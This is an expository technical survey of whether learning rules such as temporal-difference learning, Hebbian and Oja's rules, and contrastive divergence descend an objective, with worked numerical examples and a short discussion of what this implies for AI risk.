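Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, call a learning rule *effective* if it improves some single measure of performance over time. They show that a wide class of effective rules, including all the continuous-time ones, can take the form

g = −M⁻¹∇L.

Here M is a symmetric, positive definite matrix that may differ from point to point. Positive definite means that aᵀMa is greater than zero for every nonzero step a. Rules of this form are called *natural gradient descent*. M determines how long a step is, with aᵀMa giving the squared length of a. The steepest direction therefore depends on M, because "steepest" means the largest fall in the loss for a step of a given length.

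The proof is short. Let d = −∇L be the ordinary downhill direction. If the rule lowers the loss, then d·g is positive, so g points within 90 degrees of d. We need a ruler M that satisfies Mg = d, and this one does:

M = ddᵀ/(d·g) + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ,

where the vectors uᵢ span all the directions perpendicular to g. When M multiplies g, the terms with uᵢ vanish and the first term leaves exactly d. M is positive definite because aᵀMa is a sum of squares. The squares could all be zero only if a were perpendicular to every uᵢ and also to d. Being perpendicular to every uᵢ would make a a multiple of g, which is not perpendicular to d.

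For the spiral at the point (1, 0), g = (−1, 2) and d = (−1, 0), so d·g = 1. The vector u = (2, 1) is perpendicular to g. The formula gives

M = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[4, 2], [2, 1]] = [[5, 2], [2, 1]],

and multiplying g by M gives (−5 + 4, −2 + 2) = (−1, 0), as required. By this ruler the step g has length 1, while the ordinary downhill step d has length √5, or about 2.2. Both lower the loss at the same initial rate, so g gets the same fall from a shorter step.

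At (0, 1) the same recipe gives a different matrix, [[1, −2], [−2, 5]], and no single M works at every point for this loss. Even at one point, several choices of M work, because we can lengthen or shorten u. Shoji and colleagues prove that every valid M has the form above, and they calculate how distorted the best one must be. If ψ is the angle between g and d, the largest squared length that the least distorted M gives to a unit vector is (1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|) times the smallest. This ratio is 1 for plain gradient descent and about 18 for the spiral. It would be about 40,000 if the spiral's inward pull were only a hundredth as strong as its rotation, and for pure rotation no M exists.

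The loss may also rise for a while, provided it is always lower after some fixed delay than it was before. Suppose it runs 10, 12, 8, 10, 6, 8. From the third value on, each is lower than the one two steps earlier, and the averages of neighbouring pairs fall steadily: 11, 10, 9, 8, 7. The theorem then applies to the average. This extends the theorem to more rules, but such a rule descends the average loss along the path that the weights are about to take, and we need to know the rule to calculate that average.

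Mathematicians already knew the continuous-time result for systems with a strict Lyapunov function, as Shoji and colleagues acknowledge. Among other things, they add a proof that no other form of M is possible and extend the result to training in discrete steps and to noisy training. For discrete steps, they prove the natural-gradient form only when the steps are small enough, but they conjecture that it holds for any sequence of updates that improves the loss overall.

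### Rules that go in circles

Pure rotation can arise when two networks train against each other. In an example from Letcher and colleagues, one player adjusts x to lower xy and the other adjusts y to lower −xy. The first changes x at the rate −y and the second changes y at the rate x, so the combined rule is (−y, x). Each player does gradient descent on its own loss, but the pair together doesn't descend any function.

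Their practical example is the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Neither network's loss measures image quality well, so developers have no single number for tracking progress. Letcher and colleagues correct the cycling by adding a term to the update that counteracts the rotation. In one experiment where a generative network had to reproduce 16 clusters of points, ordinary simultaneous descent failed completely, but the adjusted rule converged quickly.

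Similar games arise in training language models on human preferences. A common method fits a reward to people's choices between answers and then trains the model to increase that reward. But *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) points out that these preferences can be circular, like the company board's in the previous section, in which case no reward can rank the answers correctly. The alternative is to look for a way of answering that people prefer to any rival at least half the time. If there are three answers and each always beats the next in the circle, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time.

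A model that trains against itself can settle on this mixture, though it could also keep cycling from one answer to the next. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that one simple self-play method converges with high probability, but also finds a possible source of instability and adds a correction for it.

A single network can cycle too. In the brain, the same activity strengthens some connections and weakens others, and Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025), in *Curl Descent*, imitate this by reversing the sign of gradient descent for some of a network's weights. Their smallest network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and has to learn to multiply by a target number. If the target is 1, the rule is

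dw₁/dt = w₂(1 − w₁w₂), dw₂/dt = −w₁(1 − w₁w₂).

Without the minus sign, this rule would be gradient descent on half the squared error. The minus sign keeps w₁² + w₂² constant, so the weights can only move around a circle. If they start at (0, 2), they stop near (0.52, 1.93), where the product is 1 and the error is zero. If they start at (1, 0), the product never exceeds ½, so the error never reaches zero and the weights circle forever.

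As Ninou and colleagues say, this limits the theorem of Shoji and colleagues, but only narrowly. In their larger simulations, the loss still fell as long as they reversed the rule for only a minority of neurons in the output layer. Reversing the rule for a single weight out of 1,010 made one network learn faster than gradient descent. Reversals in the hidden layer disrupted learning more, and in some architectures made the weights fluctuate chaotically.

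### Temporal-difference learning

Reinforcement learning has long relied on a rule that generally fails the symmetry test. Many of its methods estimate the *value* of each state, meaning the total reward to expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. *Temporal-difference learning* (TD learning) corrects these estimates after every step, without waiting to see how things turn out. A driver who expects a 30-minute trip, and after 10 minutes hits traffic and expects another 35, can already raise the first estimate to 45. The rule is

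θ ← θ + αδ∇V(s), with δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

V(s) is the estimated value of the current state, r is the reward received, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount below 1, and α is the step size.

*Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) explains how temporal-difference learning departs from gradient descent. We want to reduce the squared error between the estimate V(s) and the true value of state s. Since we don't know the true value, we replace it with r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. This substitute also depends on the weights, but the rule treats it as a fixed number.

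A loop of three states shows the asymmetry. Suppose A always leads to B, B to C, and C back to A, and a separate weight stores the value of each. The update for A depends on the estimate for B, but the update for B depends on the estimate for C and not on the one for A. The derivative of A's update with respect to B's estimate is therefore positive, while the derivative of B's update with respect to A's estimate is zero. These would have to be equal if the average update were the gradient of a function, so it is not. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020) gives the same argument for the linear case, where the value is a weighted sum of fixed features and the matrix in the average update need not be symmetric.

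In that linear case, TD learning still converges under standard conditions, which include updating states as often as the system visits them. These conditions don't guarantee convergence with neural networks. Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, describe the rule as descent towards a moving target. Each update reduces the error relative to the current target but also changes the weights, which moves the target. The weights can then oscillate or diverge even without noise in the data.

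Settai and colleagues prove that learning settles in very wide two-layer networks if the pull towards the best fit for the current target is stronger than a measure of how sensitive the target is to the weights. They create this pull by adding noise and a penalty on large weights. These additions also shift the point where learning settles away from the true values, by an amount they bound.

Like TD learning, most discounted "policy gradient" methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, are not actually gradient methods, as *Decoupling Learning Rules from Representations* (Thomas, Dann and Brunskill, 2017) notes.

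### How much a descended function tells us

The theorem makes it easy to say that a learning rule has an objective. M can be different at every point, and we calculate it from the rule we are trying to describe. So we learn nothing from the formula about the rule's direction beyond our starting assumption that the loss falls.

We can often choose the loss afterwards, too. In one demonstration, Shoji and colleagues take a stable linear rule that fails the symmetry test and solve an equation for a function that the rule lowers. The equation contains a matrix they can choose freely, and other choices would give other functions. The rule wasn't designed to lower any of them. Utility functions that fit any behaviour have a similar problem, but it is less severe here because rules that cycle can't be rewritten as descent on any function.

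A rule that fails the strict test can still have a purpose, because it can be optimal for an objective that covers the weights' whole path without descending any function of the weights. In *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025) ask which path through the space of weights is best when high loss and abrupt changes are both penalized. If an outside process also pushes the weights around, as a current pushes a boat, the best rule in general doesn't follow the gradient of any function. With a rotating current, the best path is a spiral that ends away from the minimum of the loss.

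Against all this, a well-chosen function can still be informative about where learning ends. Liu and Olshevsky make the best case for this, using linear TD learning. Write θ* for the weights at which the average update is zero. Their function is

f(θ) = (1 − γ)·(average squared error in the values) + γ·½·(average squared error in the change in value from one state to the next),

where both errors are measured against the values at θ*. TD learning does not follow the gradient of f. But with a suitable step size, gradient descent on f would bring the weights closer to θ* at exactly the same rate from any given point. Liu and Olshevsky can therefore reuse the standard convergence proofs for gradient descent almost unchanged, and they get better bounds on the time it takes.

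We can use f to show that learning reaches the resting point θ*, and how fast. However, f contains θ*, so we have to find θ* by other means before we can write f down. A loss that designers chose in advance can help us find the resting points themselves. In the networks of Ninou and colleagues, reversing signs leaves all the resting points of gradient descent unchanged, so the original loss still identifies every place where learning could stop. It doesn't determine which of them learning will reach, because in the two-weight network the reversal makes half of the error-free solutions unstable.

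The way distance between parameter settings is measured also matters in practice. Thomas and colleagues used gradient descent to fit a bell curve to 100,000 data points, storing the curve's width either as the standard deviation or as a power of it. These versions can represent the same curves and have the same best fit, but the one that stored the fourth power had not come close to that fit after 200,000 steps.

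Even if we could predict the final weights perfectly, we would still not know what the trained system does with them. Suppose x and y are the errors in the January and February weights of the temperature table from the first section. Gradient descent and the spiral both bring these errors to zero and produce the same table, which has no goal. DQN, the game-playing algorithm that never left the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, uses a form of TD learning whose updates are in general not the gradient of any function. Yet it produces a player that estimates how much reward each available move will lead to and picks the move with the highest estimate.

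## Hebbian learning

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb suggested how experience might change a brain. If one cell "repeatedly or persistently takes part in firing" another, the first becomes better at making the second fire. Tyulmankov (2024), in *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity*, gives the simplest formula for this idea:

Δw = η·y·x

Here x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, and w is the strength of the connection (the *synapse*) between them. The learning rate η is a small positive number. With η = 0.01, x = 2 and y = 3, w grows by 0.06.

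The rule is *local*, meaning that each connection changes based only on information available at its two ends. It contains no loss term, and no connection receives information about how well the network is performing.

### What the plain rule climbs

Take a single neuron whose output is the weighted sum of its inputs, y = wᵀx. Suppose each input averages zero, and let C be the inputs' covariance matrix, which lists the average product of every pair of inputs. Averaged over the inputs, and leaving out η, Hebb's rule becomes

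dw/dt = Cw.

C is symmetric, so the rule passes the symmetry test from the previous section. The rule is exactly gradient ascent on ½wᵀCw, half the average squared output. Each connection's update helps increase this function, even though the function does not appear in the formula.

The function has no maximum, since doubling the weights quadruples it. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variances 2 and 1, so C = diag(2, 1), and the weights start at (0.6, 0.8). The weights then grow as 0.6e²ᵗ and 0.8eᵗ, reaching about 242 and 16 by t = 3. A real neuron's weights could not keep growing like this, but the ratio between them is informative, because the weight on the input that varies more becomes increasingly large relative to the other.

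### Oja's correction

Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, stopped the growth by rescaling the weights to length 1 after every update. For small steps this is nearly the same as a rule with an extra term:

Δw = η·y·(x − y·w)

The rule is still local, because each connection needs only its own weight, its input and the neuron's output. The extra term shrinks the weights, and does so faster when the output is large. On average, again leaving out η, the rule is

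dw/dt = Cw − (wᵀCw)w.

At w = (0.6, 0.8), Cw is (1.2, 0.8) and wᵀCw is 1.36, so the update is

(1.2, 0.8) − 1.36·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.384, −0.288).

The weight on the more variable input rises and the other weight falls. The update is perpendicular to the weight vector w, so the weights move along the unit circle.

This rule fails the symmetry test because the derivative of the first component with respect to w₂ is −2w₁w₂ = −0.96, while the derivative of the second with respect to w₁ is −4w₁w₂ = −1.92. So Oja's rule is not ordinary gradient descent on any function. It still raises the average squared output as the weights move along the unit circle, from 1.36 at the start towards 2, the maximum for weights of length 1. The ratio w₂/w₁ shrinks as e⁻ᵗ, from 1.33 to 0.07 by t = 3, and the weights approach (1, 0).

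Oja proved that whenever the inputs vary more in one direction than in any other, the weights converge to that direction unless they start exactly perpendicular to it. Statisticians call the resulting weighted sum the first *principal component*, the single number that preserves the most variation in the data.

The failure of the symmetry test turns out to matter very little here. Define

U(w) = |w|² − ln(wᵀCw).

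Differentiating U shows that Oja's rule equals −½(wᵀCw)∇U. Because ½wᵀCw is a positive number, the weights always move straight down the slope of U, following the same path as gradient descent at a different speed. Shoji and colleagues showed that any effective rule descends a function if we may choose how to measure distance. For Oja's rule, we only need to rescale distance equally in all directions at each point. Unlike the function for temporal-difference learning, U contains only C and w, so we can write it down without first knowing where learning ends.

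Oja's rule therefore has an objective in every sense that matters for safety, but that objective may have little to do with what people want. The neuron learns a fixed pattern if its inputs are that pattern plus equal noise on each input, but if one flickering pixel causes most of the variation, the neuron learns to respond mainly to that pixel.

### Thresholds and spike timing

Under Hebb's plain rule, a connection between two active neurons can only get stronger. The BCM rule, named after Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro, also lets it weaken:

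Δw = η·y·(y − θ)·x

*Bienenstock-Cooper-Munro (BCM) rule* (Musacchio, 2024) describes a version in which the threshold θ follows the neuron's average output raised to a power greater than 1. Suppose the power is 2 and the average output is 2, so θ = 4. An output of 5 strengthens the active connections, while an output of 3 weakens them. If the average output doubles, the threshold quadruples, which keeps the weights from growing without limit. The neuron tends to end up responding strongly to a few inputs and weakly to the rest.

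This rule can have an exact objective too. If θ is the average of y² and the neuron is linear, the average BCM update is the gradient of

⅓·(average of y³) − ¼·(average of y²)².

The first term favours occasional large outputs, and the second penalizes a neuron that is very active overall.

Real neurons communicate through brief pulses called spikes, and the order of the spikes affects learning. In *spike-timing-dependent plasticity*, a connection strengthens if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens if it fires shortly after. Tyulmankov gives a common formula in which the change shrinks exponentially as the gap between the spikes grows. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, a 10-millisecond gap produces 61% of the maximum change and a 40-millisecond gap produces 14%. This rule is closer to Hebb's original idea than the plain product is, because a cell can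 help make another fire only if it fires first.

### Reward as a third factor

*Three-factor rules* multiply the activity of the two neurons by a third signal, which often represents reward:

Δw = η·(r − r̄)·y·x

Here r is the reward received and r̄ is the reward expected. If the expected reward is 0.4, a reward of 1 strengthens the connections that were active and a reward of 0 weakens them. The network can broadcast the same number to every connection, so no connection needs detailed information about the others.

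A small change turns this into a rule that climbs the expected reward. Suppose a single layer of neurons assigns probabilities to actions using the standard softmax formula and then picks one at random. Set y to 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others, and let p be each action's probability. Then the rule

Δw = η·r·(y − p)·x

follows the gradient of expected reward on average. Every term except the reward is available at the connection.

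Rewards often arrive long after the actions that led to them. One solution is to replace r with the error from temporal-difference learning, which compares successive predictions of future reward. The brain seems to do something similar. Tyulmankov describes experiments by Schultz and colleagues (1997) on monkeys that learned to associate a stimulus with a later reward. At first, neurons that release dopamine fired when the reward came. After training, they fired at the stimulus instead, and if the reward didn't come, their firing dropped at the time it was due. The temporal-difference error follows the same pattern.

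Another solution is an *eligibility trace*, a temporary record at each connection of which neurons were recently active. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) surveys learning rules of this kind. One of them, e-prop, combines these traces with a signal sent from the network's output to each neuron. Networks trained with e-prop have learned to play the Atari games *Pong* and *Fishing Derby*.

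Adding reward to a Hebbian rule changes what the network learns. Oja's rule learns whatever varies most in the input, whether or not it is useful, while a three-factor rule strengthens whatever tended to come before reward. That reward can depend on the state of the world outside the network.

### Local rules derived from objectives

Many other Hebbian rules also have objectives. *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning* (Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin, 2026) cites a 2016 result by Brito and Gerstner that many such rules can carry out independent component analysis or sparse coding. Independent component analysis separates mixed signals, such as two voices on one recording, and sparse coding describes each input using only a few active neurons.

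Work on *similarity matching*, by Pehlevan, Sengupta and Chklovskii among others, starts with the objective that similar inputs should produce similar outputs, and derives the learning rule from it. Optimizing for this gives a network with Hebbian connections from inputs to outputs, and inhibitory connections between the outputs that keep them from all learning the same thing. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) automates part of this work. It builds a separate loss for each layer out of simple products of local quantities, and learns how much weight to give each product.

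*From STDP to SIGReg* (Andrews, 2026) finds an objective for a simplified form of spike-timing plasticity that uses firing rates instead of spikes and omits the part of the rule that weakens connections. The simplified rule makes a layer's response to one input resemble its response to the next. On its own, this objective has a useless solution in which every neuron is always fully active. Andrews therefore adds a second mechanism that keeps the responses varied and uncorrelated, and proves that the combined update is the exact gradient of an objective for each layer. The proof treats the response to the next input as a fixed target, as in temporal-difference learning, although that response also depends on the weights.

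Andrews tested the rule on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A simple classifier using the network's responses identified 88.8% of digits correctly, but only 22.5% when Andrews removed the mechanism that keeps responses varied. The updates didn't use the digit labels, but the labels determined which images followed one another, so they gave the network some indirect help.

These objectives concern the statistics of a layer's activity, but a local rule can also reduce the loss for a whole task. In a network with many layers, developers usually compute the slopes of the loss by *backpropagation*, which passes errors backwards from the output through each layer. The update to a weight is then the sending neuron's activity multiplied by the error that reaches the receiving neuron, where Hebb's formula would use the receiving neuron's output instead of the error.

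A neuron in the brain cannot fire at a negative rate, so it is hard to see how a single neuron could carry an error that may be positive or negative. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (Abel and Ullman, 2026) uses two groups of feedback neurons. Activity in one group strengthens connections and activity in the other weakens them. If the feedback connections mirror the forward ones, the combined update is exactly the same as backpropagation's. So a network whose connections all follow a local Hebbian formula may still have an overall loss, and to find out whether it does, we would also need to know what the feedback neurons carry.

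### Gradient descent that looks Hebbian

Koplow and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent can produce updates that look Hebbian. Hebbian changes in the brain are therefore not reliable evidence against gradient descent, though researchers often treat them as such.

The cause is *weight decay*, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Take the one-weight program from the first section, whose loss has its minimum at w = 1.6. If we add a decay of 2w, the weight settles at about 1.33 instead. There, the loss still pushes the weight up by 2.67 per unit of time, and the decay pushes it down by the same amount. Hebb's rule would also push the weight up, so the loss's part of the update points in the Hebbian direction.

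The same argument works for a layer with a matrix of weights W. Let G be the average *learning signal*, meaning the update without decay, and let γ be the strength of the decay. At rest, G = γW. If h is the layer's input, the average Hebbian update is the average of Whhᵀ. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding the results gives

γ·(average of |Wh|²),

which is positive unless the layer is silent. The derivation uses nothing about where G came from, so it applies to any learning signal that balances weight decay.

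Koplow and colleagues tested this on a network with two layers of 128 neurons, which they trained to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They measured the cosine similarity between the learning signal and the Hebbian update, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The similarity was 0.93 in an example from the end of training with strong decay, and 0.05 in an example without decay.

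They also tried using the output of a second network with fixed random weights as the learning signal, which could not teach the network anything. In a small network that had to reproduce another network's outputs, the similarity averaged 0.00 without decay and 0.50 with the strongest decay. With gradient descent, the similarity rose from −0.10 to 0.59. However, the researchers chose the sign of each random update to keep the weights near a target size, so the signal pushed outwards against the decay.

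A control network of the same kind, trained on the photographs with Oja's rule, performed poorly, and by the end of training its updates had almost no similarity to the gradient of the loss. This is expected, because Oja's rule never uses the labels. Gradient descent can look Hebbian near the end of training, but that doesn't mean a Hebbian rule can replace it.

Strong noise can reverse the effect, so that the learning signal points against the Hebbian update. Some layers of larger networks also showed the reverse effect even with strong weight decay, and Koplow and colleagues don't yet have a theory of when this happens. But their result is enough to show that we can't conclude from Hebbian-looking changes that a brain or an artificial network is learning without a loss. They don't claim that the brain uses gradient descent, and they expect that it contains many truly Hebbian processes.

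### How far Hebbian networks scale

Purely local rules work well on small problems. Al Mubasher and Awad report that a network of 6,400 excitatory neurons using spike-timing plasticity reached 95% accuracy on MNIST. Results on ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, are far worse. Hua, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction*, compared several methods there:

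| Network | Training method | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHebb | SoftHebb (purely local) | 26.1% |
| DeepHebb | Hebbian size, gradient sign | 53.7% |
| DeepHebb | Backpropagation | 58.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Hebbian size, gradient sign | 73.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Backpropagation | 76.0% |

The second and fourth rows show their own method, in which backpropagation determines whether each weight should rise or fall and a Hebbian formula determines by how much. The Hebbian part improved accuracy in a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, where the full method reached 86.7%, compared with 63.2% when using only the signs from backpropagation and equal steps for every weight.

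This hybrid has an objective. If every weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss, a small enough step lowers the total loss. So the best ImageNet results with a Hebbian formula are not evidence that learning without a task loss can scale.

Purely local rules scale poorly because a weight in an early layer affects the output only through many later neurons, so the activity at its two ends isn't enough to determine whether strengthening it would help. Al Mubasher and Awad found no strictly local rule that matches backpropagation on the full ImageNet collection or in large language models. A recent rule modelled on dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive signals, trains several kinds of network competitively, including transformers (the design behind most language models), but only on smaller sets of images. Methods that send errors back through learned feedback connections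 do much better. One, Weight Mirror, had a 23.4% error rate on ImageNet, compared with 22.9% for backpropagation. Methods generally seem to scale better the more closely their updates approximate the gradient.

Part of the gap may be due to hardware. Today's AI chips are built for the large matrix multiplications that backpropagation needs, and handle scattered local updates less efficiently. Al Mubasher and Awad also discuss *neuromorphic* chips, which keep memory next to processing, as a brain does, and so remove much of that disadvantage. But these chips do not provide the missing learning rule, and developers still usually train large spiking networks on ordinary chips first.

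Hebbian learning may be more useful as one part of a larger system. *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) gives a transformer additional weights that change while it processes a single sequence. Hebbian updates to these weights worked best when feedback was sparse, as in learning a category from a few examples, and gradient-based updates worked best when it was frequent.

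### What local association implies about risk

Association alone gives little support to the outcome premise, that a system cares about lasting states of the world. Oja's rule moves the weights toward values that depend on the inputs, but it does not make the system prefer some inputs to others.

The difference matters when a network can affect what it senses. Suppose a neuron's output turns a robot's camera, so that C depends on w. Gradient ascent on the output's variance would then include a term for how changing w changes C, and could train the robot to seek out varied scenes. Hebb's rule leaves that term out. The robot could still end up staring at a lamp if turning towards it brings in more light and the light strengthens the connection that turns the camera. But if someone put a screen in front of the lamp, the rule would not lead the robot to look for a way around it. So the search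 premise also lacks support.

The trained network may still minimize something when it runs. Hopfield networks, for example, store memories with a Hebbian rule and recall them by lowering an energy function.

A global reward signal restores the outcome premise, because the network then learns to bring about whatever states of the world lead to reward. The misfit premise is as strong as under backpropagation, because making updates local doesn't bring the reward closer to what people want.

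The brain is the best evidence that local plasticity can be part of a highly capable system. People make long plans, invent methods that nobody showed them, and seek money and power for many different ends. Their synapses seem to change mostly in response to local activity and widely broadcast chemicals such as dopamine. So a system built from local rules could satisfy the search premise.

It is less clear that Hebbian learning is what makes people capable. Evolution also supplied much of the brain's wiring and its basic drives, and nobody knows all the rules by which synapses change. Koplow and colleagues say there is no strong evidence yet that the brain can do gradient descent. But Abel and Ullman cite experiments by Francioni and colleagues (2026) that found feedback signals in dendrites with opposing effects on learning, and they take these results as support for something like backpropagation.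 If they are right, much of the brain's ability may come from error signals that plain Hebbian learning lacks.

The brain also learns from reward, so it is not an example of a capable planner that learned by association alone. Anyone hoping to make an AI system safe by using Hebbian learning would have to leave out the reward signal. Without that signal, Hebbian learning has so far performed well below backpropagation, even at recognizing photographs.

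## Energy-based models

An energy-based model assigns a number, called an *energy*, to every configuration of some variables, such as the pixels of an image or a question together with an answer. A low energy means the parts fit together well. We can write the energy as E(x, y; θ), where x is the input, y is a possible answer and θ is the model's weights.

Training changes this function's parameters θ so that configurations from the data get low energies and others get high ones. Inference keeps θ fixed and searches for a y with low energy. These processes are separate, so either can minimize something even if the other doesn't.

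### How a Hopfield network recalls a pattern

The physicist John Hopfield described a simple example in 1982. Each neuron in a Hopfield network has the value 1 or −1, and a weight wᵢⱼ connects each pair of neurons. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, give the energy as

E(x) = −½ Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

if we leave out terms that favour one value of a single neuron. The sum counts every pair twice, which is why it needs the ½.

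Suppose we want three neurons to store the pattern (1, −1, 1). Hebb's rule sets each weight to the product of the two neurons' values, so w₁₂ = −1, w₁₃ = 1 and w₂₃ = −1. At the stored pattern, each of the three pairs contributes −1 to the energy, for a total of −3. If we flip the first neuron, the two pairs that include it contribute 1 each, and the energy rises to 1.

To recall the pattern, the network updates one neuron at a time. The neuron adds up its weighted inputs, h = Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ, and takes the sign of the total, or keeps its value if the total is zero. In the state (−1, −1, 1), the first neuron's total is (−1)(−1) + (1)(1) = 2, so it changes back to 1 and the energy returns to −3. The other two neurons each have a total of zero in this state, so they keep their correct values even if they are updated before the first.

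Every flip lowers the energy by 2|h|, which is 4 here. The energy is therefore a Lyapunov function, and because there are only eight states, the network must eventually settle. It may not settle at the memory, however, because the mirror image (−1, 1, −1) also has an energy of −3. The network settles there if two of the three neurons start out wrong.

This only works if the weights are symmetric, meaning that neuron 1 affects neuron 2 exactly as neuron 2 affects neuron 1. Suppose instead that neuron 1 copies neuron 2, while neuron 2 takes the opposite value to neuron 1. Starting from (1, 1) and updating neuron 2 first, the network goes to (1, −1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and back to (1, 1). As with the learning rule that purely rotates, no function can fall at every step of this loop, so the network has no energy function.

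Later Hopfield networks store patterns of real numbers and use a steeper energy function, which lets them hold many more memories. In 2020, Ramsauer and colleagues showed that one update of such a network is the same calculation as *attention*, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. This doesn't imply that a language model as a whole minimizes an energy, because each layer has different weights and transforms the result of attention further before passing it on.

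### From energies to probabilities

We can turn energies into probabilities with the *Boltzmann distribution*:

p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z.

Here Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all configurations, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-neuron network, the stored pattern and its mirror image each have a probability of 47%, and the other six configurations have 0.9% each.

A *Boltzmann machine* is a Hopfield network with random updates. As Dai and Du explain, a neuron with total input h takes the value 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2h)). In our example, the flipped neuron returns to 1 with 98% probability. If the updates continue long enough, the network visits each state with the frequency given by the Boltzmann distribution.

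The natural way to train such a model is to make the data as probable as possible. The loss L is the average of −log p(x) over the data, and its gradient is

∇L = (average of ∇E over the data) − (average of ∇E over the model's own samples).

Gradient descent on L lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of whatever the model generates. For the weight between neurons i and j, this gives

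Δwᵢⱼ = η·[(average of xᵢxⱼ in the data) − (average of xᵢxⱼ in the model's samples)].

The first term is Hebb's rule, and the second opposes it. If the data consist only of the pattern (1, −1, 1), Hebb's rule alone would change w₁₂ by −η at every step. But x₁x₂ already averages −0.93 in the model's samples, so the full rule changes w₁₂ by only −0.07η.

This rule follows the gradient of a fixed objective exactly, but nobody can compute that gradient for large networks. The second average depends on every possible state, and the number of states grows from 8 for three neurons to about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Estimating the average from samples is also slow, because the network tends to get stuck. To get from the stored pattern to its mirror image, our small network first has to make a change that has a 2% chance at each update. In a large network with deeper valleys, this can take far too long.

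### Contrastive divergence

In 2002 Geoffrey Hinton proposed a shortcut called *contrastive divergence*. Researchers often use it with a *restricted Boltzmann machine*, which has visible neurons for the data, hidden neurons for patterns in the data, and connections only between the two groups. One training step goes as follows:

1. Set the visible neurons to a training example.
2. Choose the hidden neurons' values at random, using the probabilities that the visible neurons determine, and record the product of the two values at each connection.
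3. Choose new values for the visible neurons in the same way, given the hidden ones. This produces a *reconstruction* of the example.
4. Update the hidden neurons again and record the new products.
5. Change each weight by η times the first product minus the second.

Training uses the reconstruction in place of the model's own samples. The reconstruction starts from a real example and moves only one or a few steps away, so it takes little computation to find where the model drifts from the data, and training raises the energy there. If the reconstructions have the same statistics as the examples, the weights stop changing on average.

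Hinton derived the rule from a loss that measures how much further the data are from the model's distribution than the reconstructions are. The gradient of this loss includes a term for how the reconstructions change with the weights, which Hinton left out because it is intractable and, he argued, small. Temporal-difference learning leaves out a similar term.

Without the missing term, contrastive divergence has no fixed objective. *Some investigations into energy-based models* (Tieleman, 2007) showed that its updates are not the gradient of any function. *On the Convergence Properties of Contrastive Divergence* (Sutskever and Tieleman, 2010) proved this for restricted Boltzmann machines with one-step reconstructions, and also constructed an unusual penalty on the weights that makes learning cycle forever.

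*Convergence of Contrastive Divergence with Annealed Learning Rate in Exponential Family* (Jiang, Wu and Wong, 2016) cites a proof that, for Boltzmann machines without hidden neurons, one version of contrastive divergence does follow the gradient of a function on average. That function measures how well the model predicts each neuron from all the others.

### A game with a moving objective

*Contrastive Divergence Learning is a Time Reversal Adversarial Game* (2020) shows that each single step has an objective, based on the loss of a hypothetical classifier. The classifier sees an example and its reconstruction in a random order and guesses which came first, using the probabilities that the energy model gives to the two. The paper proves that if the random updates that produce the reconstruction satisfy a standard reversibility condition, the contrastive divergence update is proportional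 to the exact gradient of this classifier's loss, with the method of producing reconstructions held fixed.

The new weights also produce different reconstructions, so the classifier has a new loss to reduce. This resembles training a generative adversarial network.

The moving objective has an advantage over the fixed one in *noise-contrastive estimation*, a related method that trains the model to distinguish data from noise that never changes. Once the model can easily recognize the noise, it learns little more. Omer and Michaeli illustrate this with data close to a spiral in a ten-dimensional space. When they made contrasting samples by adding a lot of noise to the data, most samples fell far from the spiral and soon became useless for training. When they added only a little, the samples stayed so close to the data that the model missed the spiral's overall shape. Contrastive divergence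 adapted its samples to the spiral as it learned, and did better than noise-contrastive estimation with either amount of noise.

A learning rule with no fixed objective can still converge predictably. Jiang and colleagues studied models whose energy is a weighted sum of fixed features, and proved that the error in the learned weights shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3) with n training examples. *Near-Optimality of Contrastive Divergence Algorithms* (Glaser, Huang and Gretton, 2025) improved this to n^(−1/2), the best rate any method can achieve in general. Halving the error then takes four times as much data instead of eight. If we average the weights over training and take enough sampling steps for each reconstruction, the variance of the averaged weights is at most about four times the theoretical minimum.

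In these models, contrastive divergence ends up close to where gradient descent on the likelihood would. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true distribution and that the random updates explore that distribution quickly enough. The proof doesn't cover energies computed by deep neural networks, for which the likelihood is a less reliable guide to where learning ends.

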